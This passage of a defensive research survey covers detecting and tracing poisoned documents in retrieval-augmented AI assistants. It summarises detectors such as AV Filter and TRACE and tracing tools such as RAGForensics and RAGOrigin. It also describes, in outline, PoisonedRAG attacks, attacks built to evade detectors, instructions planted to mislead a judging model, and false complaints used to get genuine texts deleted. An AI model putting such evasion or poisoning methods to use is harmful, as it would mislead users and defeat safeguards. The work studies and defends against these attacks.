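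Twelve of the 21 evaluations, including D-SCAN's, report no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use.

### Honest documents that look suspicious

Suppose someone asks whether a kettle has been recalled, and only one of the five retrieved documents is a recall notice. A good model should concentrate its attention on the notice, so the entropy of that attention should fall. The D-SCAN test can't show how often this would cause a false alarm, because its questions were chosen to need several documents, which spreads the attention in the clean cases.

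*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar detector, AV Filter, which measures each passage's share of the model's attention. If the shares are too uneven, it removes the passage with the largest share and checks again. The paper warns that when very few honest passages contain the answer, the filter may remove those passages. In the kettle example, it could discard the recall notice and leave the seller's page.

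In tests with ten passages, AV Filter wrongly removed at least one passage from about 24% of clean retrievals. This lowered accuracy by only 4 to 6%, because the remaining passages usually still contained the answer. The same error rate would lower accuracy more on an obscure subject with only one good source.

Agreement among honest documents can cause false alarms too. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, since planted texts tend to repeat the attacker's answer. TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean retrievals, but on 39% when at least three honest documents supported the same answer. The second figure comes from only 17 sets of documents.

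### When one answer in a thousand is poisoned

Half of the cases in the D-SCAN test were poisoned, but the share would probably be far smaller in ordinary use. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, and one in 1,000 is poisoned. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of poisoned answers and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
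| Clean answers | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about 2%. On a balanced test, the same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms. In general, if a share p of answers is poisoned, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Even with the 98% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate that RevPRAG reports, only about 9% of the alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

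If a service showed users a warning each time the detector flagged an answer, they would soon learn to ignore it. But the detector could still help the service choose which answers to check more thoroughly. In this example, flagged answers are about 18 times as likely to be poisoned as answers in general, and they make up only 5% of the total. The service could run removal tests on only those.

A second check on a flagged answer needs different evidence, such as who added the document or whether other sources confirm it. Running the same detector again would be a poor check, because if it flagged a clean answer for relying on one good document, it would probably do so again.

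### When the model is closed

Users of commercial chatbots can't see attention weights, and neither can most companies that build assistants on closed models. But a company that runs its own retrieval can give the same documents to an open model and read that model's attention instead.

Choudhary and colleagues tested AV Filter on GPT-4o, using the attention of a small open model, Mistral-7B, as a stand-in. On multiple-choice questions about current events, with one planted passage among ten, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 25% to 7%. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy without an attack from 66% to 60%. A stand-in can work only to the extent that both models attend to the same passages. The method also requires the full set of retrieved documents, which a chatbot's users don't normally have.

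### Attackers who know the detector

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested their detectors against attacks designed to evade them. Choudhary and colleagues tested AV Filter against such attacks, which succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, compared with 4% to 13% for ordinary PoisonedRAG texts against the same filter and models. The comparison is rough because the evasive attacks were tried on only 20 questions per set, and the researchers favoured questions on which ordinary attacks had already worked.

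These attacks also needed full access to the model and the honest passages, and up to five hours of computing for each planted text. These requirements would deter someone who wanted to influence thousands of questions, but perhaps not someone with a strong interest in a single question.

Detectors that use features of the text rather than attention may be easier to evade. When Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own text-based detector, 97.7% of the planted documents got past it. Their attacker could only observe whether the detector let a document through.

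Choudhary and colleagues argue that planted passages must leave some trace when they are in the minority, because one passage can override nine genuine ones only by having an unusually large influence on the answer. The argument doesn't apply when planted passages are in the majority. Whether a practical detector can always find the trace is an open question.

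## Tracing a wrong answer back to the database

Without a report of a wrong answer, a detector has to pick out a few poisoned answers from thousands of sound ones. Once somebody has reported one, the search is easier because an investigator can look for texts that would produce that answer. The investigator has to search beyond the model's context, because removal tests can find the influential sources in one context, but the database may hold other copies of the same claim that were not retrieved.

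*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented RAGForensics, the first system for tracing a wrong answer back to the database. The system starts from a question and the wrong answer it received, which a user might submit with the feedback button that many chatbots have.

### Retrieve, judge, set aside, repeat

RAGForensics repeats four steps for each reported answer:

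1. Retrieve the k texts that score highest for the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the reported answer and one of these texts, and ask whether the text would lead to that answer. Do the same for each of the others.
3. Set aside the texts that the model labels as responsible.
4. Retrieve again from the rest of the database, and stop when the top k contains no responsible text.

The prompt in the second step instructs the judging model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct. RAGForensics therefore looks for texts that support the reported answer, whether they are true or false. It needs no access to a model's internals, so companies that build on closed commercial models can use it too.

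The repetition is necessary because the next text in the ranking replaces each deleted one. If an attacker has planted 40 texts for one question and the system retrieves five, deleting those five only brings up the next five. RAGForensics was about equally accurate with 5 and with 40 planted texts per question. It checks only the texts near the top of the ranking, not the millions below them.

### How much it finds, and what deletion achieves

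The researchers tested three attacks (both versions of PoisonedRAG and an injected instruction) on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They planted five texts per question and collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged the texts.

RAGForensics labelled 97.4% to 99.6% of the examined texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Each search examines about five clean texts, so at the worst rate the database would lose roughly one clean text for every seven complaints. Asking the model which texts it had used was much less reliable, missing 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

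RAGForensics remained more than 96% accurate against attackers who knew about it, even when their texts included the correct answer as a disguise or claimed to lead to it. Chen and colleagues, who developed the TRACE detector, later ran RAGForensics with three small open models as judges, and it still caught 85% to 99% of PoisonedRAG attacks.

The system had answered all of the questions targeted by the attacks wrongly. Deleting the texts that RAGForensics found stopped most of the attacks, but the system often still did not give the right answer.

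| Question set | Attack success after deletion | Correct answers after deletion | Correct answers after deletion and a new correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0% | 52–56% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 6–12% | 40–54% | 96–98% |
| MS-MARCO | 0% | 80–84% | 100% |

After the deletion, the model had to answer from the next texts in the ranking, which probably often lacked the answer. For the last column, the researchers also wrote a short correct text for each question, marked it as the latest information, and told the model to prefer texts with that mark. This is boosting for a good purpose, but an attacker who discovered the mark could copy it, so the system would have to strip the mark from all other texts.

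*StateWise* (2026) reports a similar gap for records in an agent's memory. On one performance measure, agents scored 80.7% with a correct record and 45.3% with that record removed.

### Scoring responsibility

RAGForensics depends on a visible link between the text and the wrong answer, and some attacks hide that link. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same team, tested it on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The researchers think instructions inside these texts misled the judging model. Across five question sets, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after RAGForensics cleaned the database.

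Their new system, RAGOrigin, first determines how far down the ranking to look. It divides the ranked texts into groups of k and has the model answer the question from each group in turn. It stops when the model has reproduced the wrong answer from only half of the groups tested so far. If k is five and five planted texts rank first, the model reproduces the wrong answer from the first group but not the second, so RAGOrigin stops after ten texts.

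It then measures three things about each text u:

- ES(u), the similarity between the text and the question, as the retriever calculates it
- SC(u), the average log-probability that a small open model gives to the words of the question after reading the text
- GC(u), the average log-probability that the same model gives to the reported answer after reading the text and the question

The first two signals show how well a text fits the question, and the third shows how strongly it leads to the wrong answer. They correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions that Zou and colleagues derived for a successful attack. RAGOrigin rescales each signal so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the examined texts, and then averages the three:

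RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3

The marks indicate rescaled values, and RS is the responsibility score. RAGOrigin clusters the texts into two groups by score and flags the group with the higher average as responsible for the wrong answer. This doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted.

RAGOrigin found nearly all of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the clean ones. After it cleaned the database, none of the nine attacks succeeded on more than 1% of questions. A search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. In the same kind of test, ContextCite labelled only 64% to 76% of the texts correctly, and AttriBoT 53% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both methods rely on a single measure. The five planted texts per question may also have hidden one another's influence,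 as copies do in removal tests.

RAGOrigin's clustering always produces two groups, so it always marks some texts as responsible for the wrong answer. When the researchers restricted it to the top five retrieved texts, it missed 48% of those planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. Nearly all five texts were planted, but the clustering still put about half of them in the group judged not responsible. The method needs some clean texts for comparison, which is another reason to look beyond the top retrieved texts.

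It would also wrongly trace errors from the model's training to a text. The researchers suggest asking the model the same question without documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This check recognised 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. However, if the model has learned the same outdated fact that is in the database, the check would attribute the error to the model even though the database also needs correcting.

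### From a chunk to a few words

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin identify whole stored texts. An 800-token chunk may contain one false sentence among thirty useful ones, so deleting the chunk also removes useful information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which narrows the search to the characters in the text responsible for the wrong answer.

RAGCharacter needs a log, kept during normal use, of the retrieval ranking, the full prompt, the answer and the position of every chunk in the prompt. After a complaint, the software masks parts of the recorded prompt and runs the model again to see whether the error disappears. It first masks the wording of the wrong answer itself. If that fails, it tests whole chunks, then sentences in the most influential chunk, then shorter phrases, and finally shortens the best phrase by repeatedly halving it. Limits of five chunks, five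 sentences and 12 phrases per round reduce the computation.

In one example, a model reads three chunks and answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The first chunk correctly names Canberra, the second says Sydney is not the capital, and the third wrongly says that it is. Masking the third chunk suppresses the error, and further tests narrow the cause to a few words in one sentence. A search for "Sydney" would also have flagged the accurate second chunk.

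Cui and Liu scored the method with a character-level F1, which is 1 when the method marks exactly the planted characters. The averages for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. On four open models, versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin adapted to mark short passages scored only 0.28 to 0.82.

These tests counted only wrong answers that matched a planted text, and RAGCharacter uses the wording of the wrong answer to guide its search. It should therefore work best on plainly stated falsehoods. It also replays the old prompt without running retrieval again, so a successful mask doesn't guarantee that the system will answer correctly once the database is repaired.

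### A wrong refund period, from complaint to repair

Suppose a shop extended its refund period from 14 to 30 days in June. In August, a customer asks the shop's assistant how long they have to return a kettle. The assistant answers "14 days", and the customer complains because the receipt gives 30. The system retrieves three chunks for each question, and these six rank highest:

| Rank | Chunk | Refund period given |
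|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns FAQ | 14 days |
| 2 | How to post a parcel | None |
| 3 | Kettle care guide | 14 days |
| 4 | Reply template for staff | 14 days |
| 5 | Current terms of sale | 30 days |
| 6 | Refunds to gift cards | None |

A search like the one in RAGForensics first retrieves the FAQ, the parcel page and the care guide. It sets aside the FAQ and the care guide because both lead to the answer "14 days". The second retrieval returns the parcel page, the reply template and the terms of sale, and the search sets aside the template. The third returns the parcel page, the terms and the gift card page. None of these three leads to that answer, so the search stops.

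If an employee had deleted only the two chunks from the first retrieval, the model would have received both the template and the terms of sale. These contradict each other, so its answer to the next customer might still have been "14 days".

The search found three chunks that support the reported answer, but it doesn't show which refund period is right. The employee confirms the 30-day period with whoever is responsible for the terms, then corrects the FAQ and the template. The care guide is mostly about removing limescale, so the employee changes only the sentence about refunds.

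The edit history shows that somebody wrote the FAQ two years ago and colleagues copied from it, so this was an honest mistake. If one account had added all three chunks in July, the employee would have good reason to check everything else that account had added.

The correction also has to reach the stored chunks. Because chunks can overlap, it is safer to edit the original document and have the system split it again. Old text can survive in a search index. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

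Finally, the employee asks the question again in several wordings and for other products. The search covered only texts that rank highly for a question about kettles, so it could have missed the same sentence in a toaster guide. An ordinary text search for "14 days" and "two weeks" would help find such copies.

### Errors without an attacker

The refund search would have gone the same way if someone had planted the wrong figure. But the published tests used planted texts, which usually state their answer plainly, so ordinary mistakes may be harder to trace.

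Sometimes the documents are right and the model misreads them. For example, the terms might allow 14 days for opened goods and 30 for unopened ones, but the model might leave out that distinction. A judging model could then wrongly identify the terms as the source of the error, and deleting them would remove correct information from the database.

*RECTIFY* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing everyday errors like these. It first excludes cases in which the model rightly declined to answer, then sorts the remaining failures into 23 types, including cases where retrieval worked but the answer was poor. It matches each type to a suggested repair. A person reviews the suggestion, and the tool can test it in a separate copy of the system.

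### What tracing requires

Tracing starts only when someone notices the error. A customer who believes the 14-day answer may keep the kettle and never complain. Tran and colleagues describe tracing as still largely diagnostic rather than preventive. TRACE doesn't need anyone to report a wrong answer, so its alarms could supply some suspicious cases to trace, though some of the alarms would be false.

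Tracing also depends on honest reports of wrong answers. A seller could report the correct answer "this kettle has been recalled" as wrong, and RAGForensics, which does not assess truth, would probably trace it to the genuine recall notice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use false reports to get legitimate documents deleted, and recommend that a person check the findings.

Logs matter because the database may have changed since the error. RAGOrigin remained accurate when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question before starting the search. But an attacker might delete a planted text after it has caused the error, and a new search would then miss it. Logs are even more useful for a research agent, whose searches the user may never see. If an assistant has a memory, the investigator has to check that too. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a tool that ranks suspicious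 memories after harmful behaviour and removes them.

The investigator also needs control over the database. The shop can edit its own care guide, but an AI search company can't edit a misleading Reddit comment. It can exclude the page from its results, though scammers can post the same false phone number elsewhere. Neither the airline nor the customers who call that number can correct the search company's index.

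Even full control is not enough when no single text is at fault. If an answer about closing a town centre rests on four true arguments from one side, the search may flag all four, and deleting them could bias the database towards the other side. In the earlier kettle example, a search for the source of "it is safe" could lead to the manual and the buyer's guide, both genuine documents. The fault is the ranking boost that pushed out the recall notice, and RAGForensics does not examine ranking settings.
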